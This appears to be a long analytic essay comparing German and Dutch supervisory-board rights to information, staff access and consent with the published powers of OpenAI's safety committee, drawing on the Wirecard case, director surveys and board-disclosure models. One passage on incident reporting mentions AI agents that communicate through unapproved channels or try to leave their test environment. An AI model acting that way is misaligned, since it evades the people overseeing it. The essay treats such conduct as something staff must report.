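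Even then the board kept Markus Braun as chief executive. In May it reduced his responsibilities and recruited a new director for compliance. On June 18, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in the trust accounts. The board suspended Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, the same day. Braun resigned on June 19, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25. Braun has denied wrongdoing.

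In June 2021, a committee of inquiry of the German parliament criticised the supervisory board, the auditor and the regulators. The board deserves some credit for the KPMG audit, which within months exposed a hole that ordinary audits had missed for years. But it could have ordered the same audit in early 2019. It could also have treated the missing documents as a warning in themselves, since a company with real customers and real money should easily be able to prove that they exist.

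Some of the best evidence came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office who helped uncover the suspected forgeries in 2018. The material reached the *Financial Times* after the internal inquiry had stalled and Gill had left the company. The newspaper published his findings before the supervisory board took any visible action.

### What Germany changed in 2021

The Bundestag responded with the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity, most of which took effect on July 1, 2021. All "public-interest entities", which include listed companies and most banks and insurers, must now have an audit committee. Each committee member may get information directly from the heads of the departments that handle the committee's subjects, including accounting, internal control, risk management and internal audit.

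The member must make the request through the committee's chair, who must share the answer with the whole committee. The management board must then be told without delay that the committee has obtained the information. A member does not need to suspect wrongdoing to make a request, so the new right is much easier to use than the exceptional one that lawyers had recognised before.

Other changes should help the committee ask better questions. The supervisory board must now include one expert in accounting and another in auditing, whereas the law used to require only one financial expert. This fits a lesson Hopt drew from the financial crisis, that independence is good but overseers also need long experience and expertise. When the auditor attends a meeting as an expert, the managers stay out unless the board or committee considers their presence necessary.

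The direct route still would not have helped much at Volkswagen, because it gives access to the people who run financial and control departments, and the deception there began among engine developers. An audit committee could have asked the head of risk management about diesel emissions, but this would have helped only if the committee already suspected a problem and the head of risk management knew about it.

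The new right might not have been enough at Wirecard either. Prosecutors later charged the company's head of accounting alongside Braun, so a committee that used the right in 2018 might have received another false answer. Direct access to a department head removes one layer between the overseer and the facts, but it doesn't help when the head is involved in the wrongdoing, and the Act gives the committee no similar right to question the head's subordinates.

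The duty to notify the management board is a further limit, because department heads know that their bosses will soon learn of the conversation. The rule protects managers' authority, but it seems badly suited to cases in which the managers are under suspicion. Routing every request through the chair causes a similar problem, because a chair close to the managers could discourage awkward questions.

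The reform also neither entitles nor obliges a worried department head to approach the committee uninvited. Since 2023, a separate German law has required employers with at least 50 staff to run a channel for whistleblowers, but the company decides who operates it, and the supervisory board need not receive the reports. The Dutch code is better on this point because it lets employees take a complaint about a manager straight to the supervisory board's chair.

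### How OpenAI's arrangements compare

OpenAI's safety committee has one clear advantage over a German or Dutch supervisory board. Its chair can attend every meeting of the board that runs the business, whereas supervisory directors have no general right to attend the management board's meetings. The committee's remit is also safety, so managers cannot leave a dangerous model out of their reports on the ground that they only have to report on finances.

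The committee's published rights to investigate are weaker. It can require reports from OpenAI's leadership, but no published rule lets one member demand a report alone, as a German supervisory director can, which matters for a member as worried as Christiano. The Foundation can borrow staff from the company, but that is not a right to question a particular employee about a particular test. No published rule lets the committee send its own experts to examine the company's records either, as section 111 allows a German supervisory board to do.

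The largest gap is in incident reporting. In June 2026, the German rule would have required OpenAI's managers to report the AI agents' suspicious activity only if the managers had recognised it as an important event. The Dutch code has a lower threshold, because a sign of a suspected irregularity is enough. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI agent's behaviour counts as an irregularity, since the drafters had human misconduct in mind. A rule for an AI company could settle this by listing the events that staff must report, such as an agent communicating through an unapproved channel or trying to leave its test environment. It could also have those reports go to the committee and the managers at the same time.

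The table covers only the published rules. OpenAI's unpublished contract with the Foundation may give the committee more.

| Right | Germany | Netherlands | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Managers report on plans yearly and on business at least quarterly | Managers supply necessary information in time and report on strategy, risks and controls yearly | The chair receives what the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they receive on safety |
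| Right to ask | The board, or any one member, can demand a report at any time | Supervisory directors must seek what the board needs and ask in writing if in doubt | The committee can require reports from leadership; no published right for a single member |
| Access to staff | Audit committee members can question certain department heads through the chair, and managers must then be told | The board of a listed company can question officers and require them to attend | The Foundation can borrow company staff; no published right to question a chosen employee |
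| Own experts | The board can hire experts to inspect books, records and assets | The board can take professional advice at the company's expense | The Foundation can request research and other support; no public sign that the committee has its own staff |
| Duty to report incidents | Managers must tell the chair about important events | At listed companies, managers must tell the chair without delay about signs of material misconduct or irregularities | No published duty to tell the committee |

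## What supervisory directors are told in practice

German and Dutch rules require managers to keep supervisory directors informed, but Volkswagen and Wirecard show that managers can fail badly at this. Scandals are poor evidence of what happens in an ordinary year at an ordinary company, so researchers have asked supervisory directors what they learn and how. These studies, which are small and mostly Dutch, suggest that directors have even more trouble questioning managers than getting information from them.

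### The difficulties Dutch directors report

Peij, Bezemer and Maassen (2012), in *The effectiveness of supervisory boards*, studied Dutch boards in three stages. The first stage used self-assessments that 11 boards, nine of them at large non-profit organisations, had completed between 2007 and 2009. A training institute ran the assessments by interviewing the chief executive and the chair, asking every director about the board's strengths and weaknesses, and having the whole board discuss the results. The researchers sorted the 120 problems described in the 11 reports into 17 types.

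In June 2010 the researchers sent a questionnaire about these types to 143 current and former supervisory directors, and 34 replied. Respondents marked the problems they had experienced and rated the importance of each type from 1 to 5. That autumn the researchers interviewed five prominent directors of listed companies to check the findings. The table shows seven of the 17 types.

| Problem | Directors who had experienced it | Importance (1 to 5) |
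|---|---|---|
| Questioning executives | 82% | 4.6 |
| Working relations with executives | 68% | 4.3 |
| Effectiveness of board meetings | 50% | 3.9 |
| Information from executives | 47% | 4.4 |
| Unclear division of roles between the boards | 47% | 4.2 |
| Attention to particular subjects, such as risk management | 44% | 3.9 |
| Integrity | 21% | 4.8 |

When questioning executives, directors struggled mostly with knowing when to stop. They wanted to trust the executives but also wanted proof, and found it hard to keep pressing after an incomplete answer. One described a chief executive who persuaded the board not to ask detailed questions about daily management. Some admitted that they had given up too easily. A single German director can demand a report, but that right is much less useful if the director accepts a vague reply.

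Complaints about information were more varied. Some directors received too little and thought the executives were unwilling to provide more. Others received far too much, including one who described "a tsunami of data". Several said that the papers relied heavily on short-term financial figures or had little to do with what directors needed. Sometimes adequate information arrived late, or even after the supervisory board had made its decision.

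A broad legal right to information does not solve information overload and may make it worse. If a warning about an AI model is deep in a long set of papers for OpenAI Group's board, Zico Kolter will have received it but may not notice it in time.

Bad relations between the boards also affected what directors learned. Respondents described hidden agendas and executives who used their better knowledge as a tactical advantage. Some disputes became personal and ended with an executive or a supervisory director leaving. In quieter disputes, executives carried out the supervisory board's decisions half-heartedly or repeatedly reopened them. An overseer who orders extra safety tests therefore also needs a way to check that staff ran them properly.

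These answers are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Even if the 34 directors had been a random sample, the true share with information problems could be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. But all 143 people who received the questionnaire had trained at the same institute. Many were new to the work, and their organisations ranged from charities to listed companies. The percentages also count directors who had ever had a problem, so they do not mean that 47% of boards are badly informed.

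Directors can also complain about late or confusing papers, but they cannot report a problem that managers hid from them, and this weakness of self-reports matters a great deal for safety. In 2014 a member of Volkswagen's supervisory board might well have told a researcher that the information the board received was fine. The survey probably captures everyday problems with information much better than serious concealment.

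Peij also ran a private training institute for directors at the time, and the article recommends training and outside evaluation of boards. This is a reason to be more careful about these remedies, which the researchers did not test, but not to dismiss the findings, since the directors' complaints are specific and often unflattering to themselves.

### How directors try to learn more

*How two-tier boards can be more effective* (Bezemer, Peij and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up study, used interviews and a questionnaire and found the same three main difficulties among Dutch directors: asking critical questions, the information gap between the boards, and relations with individual executives. Directors responded by changing how the board worked and by attending to personal relationships. Policymakers, according to Bezemer and his colleagues, have mostly concentrated instead on who should sit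 on boards.

One participant in the earlier study advised directors to keep asking challenging questions and to talk to other people in the firm. To clear up confusion about roles, most respondents suggested putting the subject on the supervisory board's agenda and then settling it with the executives. Peij and his co-authors add that a stronger company secretary could help close the information gap.

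In its self-assessment, one board complained that it never met without executives or other managers in the room, and that its members talked too little between meetings. Both habits make it harder for directors to learn that others share their doubts. A supervisory director in the study said he often felt like "a guest of the executive board".

Private meetings are an easy remedy for OpenAI's safety committee because none of its members are employees, but they only help members share what they already know. To learn new facts, members have to reach people inside the company.

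Informal conversations with staff may be less private than directors hope. Arons (2014), in *Book presentation Corporate Boards in Law and Practice*, reports a seminar where several experienced Dutch directors discussed their work. Rients Abma, then director of the institutional investors' organisation Eumedion, asked whether senior managers below the management board should be able to inform the supervisory board directly. Jos Streppel, who chaired the supervisory board of the telecoms company KPN at the time, answered that in practice nothing reaches a supervisory board without the management board's knowledge.

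Streppel was describing his own experience. Other companies may be more open, and the Dutch code lets supervisory directors question officers directly. But employees who expect their bosses to hear about a conversation will be careful in it, and the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 have probably made employees there more careful.

### Who prepares the papers

Much of what a supervisory board reads passes through the company secretary. For *Role ambiguity and conflicts*, Peij, Bezemer and Maassen (2015) sent a questionnaire to 326 Dutch secretaries in March 2014 and received 99 usable replies from people who had worked with two-tier boards. Almost half of the respondents worked in healthcare, and only 9% for listed companies.

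When asked about their effect on the organisation, 46% of the secretaries gave the highest rating to their role in managing the flow of information from the management board to the supervisory board. Only 7% rated their influence on the supervisory board's decisions that highly. The secretaries may have underestimated this influence, because whoever controls the length, order and timing of the papers also affects what a board can sensibly decide.

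About 93% of secretaries often dealt with the management board, but only 48% often dealt with the supervisory board. When asked for the main challenge of the job, 17% of those who answered named conflicting loyalties. The figure rose to 28% when secretaries could name three. Some found it particularly hard to work for both boards when the two disagreed.

Time pressure was a more common complaint, with 36% naming it as their main challenge. A separate 11% named problems with information, including one secretary who was "always struggling to obtain information on time that is complete". Another secretary put a lot of effort into correcting and improving the managers' proposals. This makes the papers clearer, but it could also hide from directors how poorly managers had thought a proposal through.

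A supervisory board can get late or thin papers even when no one intends to mislead it. A busy secretary who has to chase several departments may send whatever has arrived by the deadline. At an AI company, test results often come in just before a release, so such delays could do as much damage as concealment.

The secretaries were rating their own importance, which Peij and his colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the results. The sample also came from a training institute and professional networks. *Exploring the key challenges facing company secretaries in a two-tier board context* (Peij and Bezemer, 2021) later analysed written answers from a much larger group of 291 Dutch secretaries and again found that many different factors made the job difficult. Neither study compared the documents managers had with those directors received, which would be the most direct way to measure what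 directors aren't shown.

OpenAI has not said who prepares papers for its safety committee. If company staff do it, they face the same divided loyalty as the Dutch company secretaries. Their conflict is probably stronger unless the committee can block their dismissal, as a Dutch supervisory board can for the secretary.

### When the board hears of a decision

Directors can receive accurate board papers and still come to a decision too late to change much. *On the functions of supervisory boards in the Netherlands* (Postma and van Ees, 2000) draws on a theory by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen that helps explain why. The theory divides a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. In a large company, managers usually do the first and third steps, and the board does the second and fourth.

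This division stops managers from judging their own work. It also means that a supervisory board tends to get involved at the approval stage, when managers have already compared the options and dropped most of them. The board may see only the option they chose, whereas a unitary board includes executives who can explain the others.

Arthur van der Poel, speaking at the 2014 seminar, had experience of both kinds of board. He chaired the supervisory board of the chip equipment maker ASML and sat on the one-tier board of the security firm Gemalto. He said that a one-tier board "owns the strategy", while in a two-tier company managers prepare the strategy and the supervisory board approves it.

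Calkoen (2011) compares British, American and Dutch boards in *The One-Tier Board in the Changing and Converging World of Corporate Governance*, and treats early information, information gathered on site and access to lower managers as points on which one-tier and two-tier boards differ. The Dutch government's guide for businesses, *One-tier or two-tier board as a governance model*, suggests that members of a one-tier board may get information earlier and in more detail. Neither source measures how much earlier. One of the 11 Dutch boards in the 2012 study complained that managers involved it too late, and asked for clearer points at which it would decide.

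Abma told the seminar that 44% of Dutch listed companies had an executive committee, a group of senior managers that takes many decisions although most of its members do not sit on the management board. He warned that this increases the distance between the supervisory board and the people who run the business day to day. Streppel replied that the insurer Aegon had dealt with the problem by having the whole committee attend every supervisory board meeting and requiring the management board to approve the committee's decisions. Abma answered that many other companies had done neither.

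OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a similar layer, and neither Kolter nor Paul Christiano has any published right to attend its discussions. As observers on the company's board, they are closer to the decision than a German or Dutch supervisory director would be. But if the group considered and rejected a month of extra testing, the observers may never learn that anyone suggested it. OpenAI could easily copy Aegon's solution by having members of the advisory group attend the safety committee's meetings.

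### Whether directors are better informed than they were

German evidence suggests that supervisory boards became more involved after the financial crisis. *Supervisory boards and their new role as a strategic business coach* (Eulerich and Stiglbauer, 2012) compares interviews with 24 chairs and vice-chairs of large listed companies, held between February and August 2010, with an earlier study by Grothe, who questioned 46 supervisory directors in 2004 and 2005.

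In the earlier study, 53% of respondents said that managers set the company's strategic goals and simply informed the supervisory board. By 2010 only 8% said this, and 79% said that managers submitted the goals to the board for its advice or acceptance. The share of supervisory boards that met as soon as there was evidence of a crisis rose from 35% to 67%.

However, they were not much more involved at the start of the process. In 2010, 83% described their board's part in defining the assumptions behind the strategy as passive, up from 72% in the earlier study. No one in either study worked at a company where the supervisory board wrote the first draft of the goals. German boards had apparently gained a better chance to object to a finished proposal, but not much more influence over its contents.

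Directors also wanted more information. The share who thought managers should report monthly on strategic milestones rose from 11% to 62%, and the share who thought they needed information about the interests of groups such as employees and customers rose from 7% to 71%. These figures do not establish that managers supplied the information. Eulerich and Stiglbauer note that supervisory boards still relied on reports from management, and they recommend giving boards money and a professional office of their own, since most members work part-time.

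The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Everyone interviewed in 2010 was a chair or vice-chair, while the earlier group included ordinary members. Older German research cited by Eulerich and Stiglbauer found that chairs and vice-chairs had more information and better access to it than other members. The earlier interviews also took place during a period of growth, when directors had less reason to ask for frequent reports.

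OpenAI's arrangements could produce the same inequality, because the California memorandum protects only the chair's observer rights. If Christiano lost his observer seat, he would depend on Kolter or the overlapping directors for information about the company.

More recent Dutch surveys suggest that boards remain uneasy about risk. In *Ziet commissaris door lage zon de horizon nog wel?*, a benchmark survey of supervisory directors, Klaassen, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) gave risk management a red light and asked whether boards have the right risks in view. Any overseer can closely follow a list of known risks and still miss the one that matters. The survey's second part, Grant Thornton's *Adviesrol rvc onvoldoende geëvolueerd en geëvalueerd* (2025), examines what contributes to good information and which route it should take to the board, so Abma's question was still being asked a decade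 later.

Most of these studies draw on answers from overseers, not managers. In *Toenemende invloed van de RvC of RvT*, Lange (2024) instead surveyed Dutch executives in confidence about the growing influence of their supervisory boards. Executives are well placed to say when a board's questions reveal a problem and when they only create work. Surveying managers and supervisory directors at the same company would be better still, because researchers could then see where their accounts differ.

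The Monitoring Commissie Corporate Governance Code's *Rapport monitoring boekjaar 2024* gives a more favourable official view. It reports that a review completed in late 2023 confirmed that the Dutch system of corporate governance works effectively and has broad support. The review covered the whole system, including shareholders' rights and the code itself, which the committee is responsible for monitoring. Directors could therefore still have regular trouble getting what they need from managers.

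### How much of the trouble comes from having two boards

*Board modellen* (Hol and Peij, 2025) points out that unitary boards dominate much of the international literature, so more is known about them. Researchers can therefore check whether Dutch complaints are peculiar to two-tier companies, but only by comparing separate studies, because none of the surveys described here followed a company that changed from one structure to the other. Peij and his co-authors saw an opportunity for such a study in the law that has let Dutch companies choose a unitary board since 2013.

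Directors on single-tier boards also have difficulty questioning executives. Critics called American boards passive in the early 1970s. In a 1995 study of British boards by Pettigrew and McNulty, quoted by Peij and colleagues, a director recalled that he and his colleagues were "decorations to be admitted and entertained once a month". His experience was much like that of the Dutch director who felt like a guest, although the British director sat on the same board as the executives.

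Social pressure is one reason. American research by Westphal and Khanna found that directors distance themselves from colleagues who break the board's unwritten norms. In *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues identify psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up without suffering for it, as important to whether outside directors monitor managers. They emphasise how the chair leads the board. A chair can help by inviting doubts and by returning to a question that an executive has avoided. At OpenAI this would be Kolter's job on the safety committee and Bret Taylor's at meetings of the company's board.

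Directors also depend on managers for information under both structures, but having two boards probably makes this worse. Peij and his co-authors give two reasons, which are plausible but not based on measurements. No executive takes part in supervision, so the information gap may appear earlier, and separate meetings make it harder for the two sides to build trust.

Late involvement is the problem that depends most on having two tiers, because that structure places overseers at the approval stage. The secretaries' divided loyalty also depends on it, at least in the Dutch form, since it comes partly from serving two boards that may disagree. A secretary to a unitary board can also face pressure from a chief executive, but answers to only one board.

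These differences are smaller in practice. *On the supposed independence of two-tier boards* (Maassen and van den Bosch, 1999) compared the formal Dutch structure with practice at the largest listed companies and questioned whether their supervisory boards were as independent as the law implied. Calkoen describes how Dutch supervisory boards became a "one-and-a-half-tier system" over about 30 years. Dutch supervisory directors may therefore be closer to managers than their German counterparts are, and Dutch surveys may understate the effect of a strict separation.

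The people with experience of both systems disagree about which is better. Van der Poel thought neither model was better in normal circumstances and that directors' competence, energy and available time mattered more. Kees Storm, who had chaired supervisory boards of companies in severe crises, came to prefer a unitary board because it let him influence decisions and take control in a crisis. His argument is more about power than information, but it is relevant to safety overseers, whose work matters most in a crisis. Storm was also one of the five directors interviewed for the 2012 study, so the seminar and that study are not entirely independent evidence.

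Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that knowing less than managers is part of what makes outside directors effective. This is partly right, because an outsider who does not share the managers' assumptions may ask a basic question that they stopped asking long ago. But the benefit depends on managers answering honestly and on the outsider knowing enough to judge the answer. Kolter and Christiano, both AI experts, are better equipped to judge the answers than most outside directors, though their expertise would help them much less with an incident that nobody had mentioned to them.

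## Why managers may tell a strict overseer less

An outsider's basic questions help only if managers answer them honestly. But the more willing an overseer is to stop a plan, the more a manager risks by pointing out its flaws. Economists have modelled when this risk leads managers to keep quiet.

### The friendly-boards model

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors them. In their model, shareholders want the most valuable project, while the chief executive has private reasons to prefer other projects and wants to keep control of the choice. The board's preferences lie between the two, and a more independent board is closer to the shareholders.

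Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options that nobody else knows, and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the board decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses it, with the board's advice.

Sharing information with the board helps the chief executive because a board that knows the facts gives better advice. But the chief executive also risks losing control, because an informed board would make a better choice if it took over and so has more reason to try. An independent board tries hardest because it disagrees with the chief executive most. Beyond some level of independence, the chief executive stops sharing information, and the shareholders end up with a strict board that knows little.

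Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board if they gain more from better-informed decisions than they lose from weaker monitoring. Adams and Ferreira conclude only that friendly boards can be best, so a stricter board may still be better for many companies.

A later model suggests that friendly boards might suit AI companies. *Biased Boards* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage. It adds that shareholders can encourage communication by giving the chief executive more equity, which makes wasteful expansion less attractive.

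Neither remedy suits safety oversight well. In these models, shareholders bear the losses from weak monitoring and also gain from better advice, so it can make sense for them to accept weaker monitoring in exchange for better advice. When an AI model causes a disaster, much of the loss falls on people who gained nothing from the company's better decisions. Equity could make the problem worse, since a chief executive with more shares has more to lose from a delayed release. The models are more useful for predicting what managers will disclose than for deciding how friendly a safety overseer should be.

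### Splitting advice from monitoring

Adams and Ferreira use the same reasoning to compare unitary and two-tier boards, and conclude that neither is better in every case. If a supervisory board only monitors, the chief executive gains nothing by confiding in it, so the board must rely on public information and whatever it can find out for itself. But shareholders can make it as strict as they like, because the chief executive already doesn't confide in it.

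Splitting the roles therefore makes sense when the chief executive's private interests are the main danger, and combining them makes sense when the board badly needs information only the chief executive has. Both conclusions assume that the supervisory board gives no advice the chief executive values, and that the people who advise the chief executive don't pass on what they hear. Real supervisory boards often give advice, so the roles are rarely as separate as in the model.

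OpenAI's safety committee fits neither case neatly. Its formal job is oversight, but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano know enough about AI to give managers useful advice. The overlapping directors could also tell the committee what they hear from managers at the company's board.

### What Swedish directors report

Adams (2009) later tested part of the theory in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* by sending a survey to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies. Of the 628 who replied, 502 were directors, who rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 6.

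Directors who said the chief executive often asked for their advice were more likely to feel that they had received enough information about a recent strategic decision. The model predicts this, but chief executives may simply consult the directors they already trust and tell them more.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that managers hide much, since directors agreed on average that they received enough information, with a score of 4.8. But few of them were strict overseers, as the average score was only 2.5 for the statement that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy. Satisfied directors may also not have noticed what managers left out. The Dutch surveys have the same weakness.

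Directors who worked in the same industry as the company generally felt better informed, but less so if they saw themselves mainly as monitors. This result is especially relevant to Kolter and Christiano. Managers may have been more guarded with expert monitors, or the experts may have been better at noticing what was missing.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can separate the effect of an overseer's strictness from the effect of an approval right. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Adams and Ferreira.

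Suppose a manager knows of a fault in a new AI model. Telling the overseer brings advice worth *a* to the manager. It also brings a chance *p* that the overseer intervenes, which would cost the manager *b*. The manager shares the fact if

*a* > *p* × *b*

Now suppose the company cannot release the model without the overseer's approval. An overseer who notices a gap in the papers will hold up the release until someone explains it, and the delay costs the manager *d*. If *q* is the chance that the overseer notices, the manager shares the fact if

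*a* + *q* × *d* > *p* × *b*

The table uses *a* = 2, *b* = 10 and *d* = 4.

| Overseer | *p* | *q* | Benefit of sharing | Cost of sharing | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, no approval right | 0.1 | n/a | 2 | 1 | Shares |
| Strict, no approval right | 0.5 | n/a | 2 | 5 | Hides |
| Strict, approval right, always notices a gap | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Shares |
| Strict, approval right, notices one gap in four | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | Hides |

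Without an approval right, the lenient overseer stops one fault in ten, while the strict overseer stops none because the manager never mentions faults to it. With an approval right, the manager tells the strict overseer about the fault only if *q* is above 0.75.

The example ignores the chance that an overseer who notices a gap then finds the fault and intervenes anyway. Including that chance makes hiding riskier, but the manager in the last row still hides the fault, because the expected cost of sharing falls only from 5 to 3.75.

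The overseer could also try to get the manager to tell the truth by threatening a longer delay. With *q* at 0.25, the manager's loss from the delay would have to be more than 12, three times as much as before. Tripling the chance of noticing a gap would have the same effect, and an honest manager would have little reason to object to it.

Overseers are more likely to intervene over a serious fault than a minor one, so *p* rises with the seriousness of the news. A manager might therefore readily report small problems and hide a large one. An overseer who receives regular reports of small problems could easily conclude that managers are being open.

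Researchers could test two predictions. The first is that observers without a vote hear about problems earlier and more fully than overseers who can block a decision, though the observers can do less about those problems. The second is that giving an overseer an approval right increases what managers disclose only if the overseer can tell when something is missing, for example because it has its own staff or requires reports in a fixed format.

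Managers can speak freely in front of an ordinary board observer because the observer cannot stop them, but Kolter chairs a committee that can halt a release. His seat on OpenAI Group's board lets him hear the discussion but probably doesn't make it more candid. Managers who wanted to keep a doubt from him could settle it before the meeting. The committee's approval right is therefore much weaker if, as critics suspect, the committee has no staff to spot what the papers omit.

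### When managers design the tests

In the friendly-boards model, the chief executive already has the information and chooses whether to reveal it. AI companies often have to test their AI systems to get the information, and managers can influence what the tests measure. *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) studies this situation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about friendly boards.

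In the model, the chief executive likes expansion more than the shareholders do and needs the board's approval for each project. Everyone can see the value of a routine project. For a novel project, the chief executive sets the pass mark of a test, and the board learns only whether the project passed.

For example, suppose a novel project is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 10. Shareholders want every project worth more than 0, and the chief executive wants every project worth more than −6. If the chief executive sets the pass mark at −6, the projects that pass are worth 2 on average. A neutral board, which wants the same projects as the shareholders, approves them all, including some that lose money. So does a slightly stricter board that insists on an average of 1. A board that insists on an average of 5 forces the chief executive to raise the pass mark to 0, the lowest mark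 at which the projects that pass average 5.

The same strict board will turn down a routine project worth 3, which shareholders would have liked. Gregor and Michaeli find that the best board is therefore either neutral or very strict. A slightly strict board rejects good routine projects without changing how the chief executive tests novel ones. A very strict board works best when the chief executive is strongly biased towards expansion, and a neutral board works best when most projects are routine.

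A neutral board is best if it can bind itself in advance to a higher standard for novel projects. An up-to-date written standard can substitute for a strict temperament, but the safety committee lacked one for GPT-6 Astra.

In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the chief executive can choose a lenient test but cannot lie about the result, so the model doesn't show that strictness would draw out facts that managers already know and want to hide. It applies best to the choice of safety tests, where it suggests that an overseer should be hard to satisfy. When a board has the expertise to investigate easily for itself, the best board is more likely to be strict, but less extreme in its strictness.

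### A laboratory experiment

Real companies differ in so many ways that the effect of their boards is hard to isolate. Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2008), in *Board Structures Around the World*, dealt with this by paying university students to play directors.

The students worked in groups of seven, with some as "insiders" and the others as outsiders called "watchdogs". In each round, the insiders drew a chip from a bucket of 50 white chips, which stood for a good project, and 50 red ones, which stood for a bad project. The watchdogs did not see the chip. The group could talk before voting on whether to accept the project.

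Insiders earned at least $2.70 if the group accepted a project and at most $1.80 if it refused. Watchdogs could expect $2.10 from accepting a good project, $0.30 from accepting a bad one and $1.50 from refusing. When an insider's vote went against the group's decision, all the insiders faced a one-in-five chance of losing $0.75. Each session lasted 10 rounds, but the students did not know this in advance.

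In the two-tier version, four insiders voted first. If most of them wanted the project, one of them reported the vote to three watchdogs and answered their questions. The watchdogs could block the project if at least two of them voted against it. In the unitary versions, everyone discussed the chip together and voted at the same time.

| Board | Share of rounds with the right decision | Rounds with a bad project in which every insider voted against it |
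|---|---|---|
| Unitary, 6 watchdogs and 1 insider | At least 93.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Unitary, 4 watchdogs and 3 insiders | 93.3% | 28 of 33 |
| Two-tier, 3 watchdogs and 4 insiders | 80% | 19 of 34 |
| Unitary, 3 watchdogs and 4 insiders | 61.7% | 3 of 28 |

The results fit the approval-right half of the worked example. Insiders who could outvote the watchdogs usually pushed bad projects through, while insiders who needed the watchdogs' consent were much more honest. The watchdogs always knew that the insiders had seen a chip, so they knew what to ask about. Real overseers often lack this advantage, so the experiment may overstate how well approval rights work.

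Gillette and colleagues expected the two-tier board to match the unitary board with a watchdog majority, since the watchdogs could block a project in both. The two-tier board did worse, mainly because it refused more good projects. When the project drawn was bad, the two boards' decisions did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute the gap to the order of voting and to how members communicated. The watchdogs on a two-tier board heard from a single representative, which may have left them more suspicious.

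The two-tier board's excess caution would be a serious fault in an ordinary company, but it is more tolerable in a safety overseer because delaying a safe AI model usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. However, managers who see an overseer refuse good projects may start to work around it, and a 10-round game is too short to show that.

The experiment provides little evidence about friendly boards because its watchdogs had no useful advice to give, so insiders had no reason to confide in them except to win their votes. No group included an observer who could listen but not vote, the closest match to an ordinary board observer.

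Students playing for a few dollars are also unlike executives whose careers depend on a product. Gillette and colleagues reply that professionals and students have behaved similarly in other economic experiments. That is a fair reply for simple bargaining, but these students had no colleagues to protect and no risk of being sued.

### Why managers may share bad news anyway

The friendly-boards model leaves out legal duties to report, such as those German managers have. In the worked example, a legal penalty gives managers another reason not to hide information, but it applies only if someone finds out. OpenAI's published rules contain no such duty towards the committee, so a penalty there would have even less basis.

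Reputation matters too, because managers and overseers meet repeatedly. An overseer who catches a manager hiding something will probably check everything afterwards. Gillette and colleagues tested this by keeping some groups together for the whole session and reshuffling others after every round. Staying together clearly helped insider-controlled boards, which accepted fewer bad projects, but made little difference to the others.

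Reputation therefore seems most useful where the overseer is formally weak. But it can also work badly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, one of three lasting groups accounted for most of the refusals of good projects. The researchers suggest that small differences in the first few rounds can shape how a group behaves from then on. A safety committee that starts out on bad terms with managers could stay that way for a long time.

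Some managers will also tell the truth because they think they should. The lone insiders in the experiment voted against every bad project, although game theory predicted that watchdogs could not trust them. Many people at OpenAI presumably care about the Foundation's mission, and some may want an overseer to stop them if they are wrong. But a manager who is loyal to the mission and believes the world is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of its competitors could keep a fault from the committee with a clear conscience.

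Finally, dozens of people besides the chief executive may know about a failed test, and any of them could tell the committee. This makes concealment harder than the models suggest, provided that staff know how to reach the committee and do not fear for their jobs if they do.

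## The power to refuse decisions and to choose who decides

An overseer who learns of a problem also needs some power over the people responsible for it. Supervisory boards can refuse consent to particular decisions, and they can appoint and dismiss the managers who make them. Refusing consent can stop a single decision quickly, while choosing the managers affects every decision, but slowly.

### What German managers need consent for

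German supervisory boards could once choose whether to reserve any decisions for their consent. Since a 2002 reform, Hopt explains, either the company's articles or the board must name types of transaction that need the board's consent. Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act lets the company choose which types. Lists typically include the annual budget, large acquisitions and loans above a set amount. Because they mostly cover financial decisions, managers could launch a hazardous product without the board's consent.

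Some German lawyers want the approval requirement to cover every fundamental decision, which Hopt thinks would go too far. One reason for caution is that directors find it harder to criticise a decision they have approved. A safety committee that signs off every model would face the same difficulty after an accident.

A German supervisory board can, at short notice, add to the list of transactions that need its consent. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice held that a board may require its consent for a single transaction, and must do so when nothing else would stop managers from breaking the law. A board that hears of a dangerous plan in time can therefore give itself a veto if a majority agrees.

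If the board refuses a transaction, managers can ask the shareholders to approve it, but they need three-quarters of the votes cast. Managers almost never do this, because calling a shareholders' meeting takes at least 30 days and would make the dispute public. Shareholders would also be the wrong judges of a safety dispute, because they bear the cost of a delay while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

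The veto binds the managers but not outsiders, so a contract that managers sign without the board's consent is usually still valid. The board can dismiss them or claim damages, but in 2018 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a manager who had acted without consent to defend himself by showing that the board would have agreed. This weakness matters more for AI than for ordinary business, because damages may make up for a bad acquisition, but a company can't recall a model once its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are on other people's computers. A safety committee would be better protected if the company's release system could not publish a model without the committee's sign-off.

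A supervisory board also cannot run the company. It can refuse a launch, or approve it on the condition that managers run more tests, but it cannot order them to build a new safeguard. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more power here because it can require safety measures directly.

German managers remain liable for a decision that breaches their duties even if the supervisory board approved it. AI companies should adopt the same rule, since executives might otherwise treat the safety committee's sign-off as ending their own responsibility.

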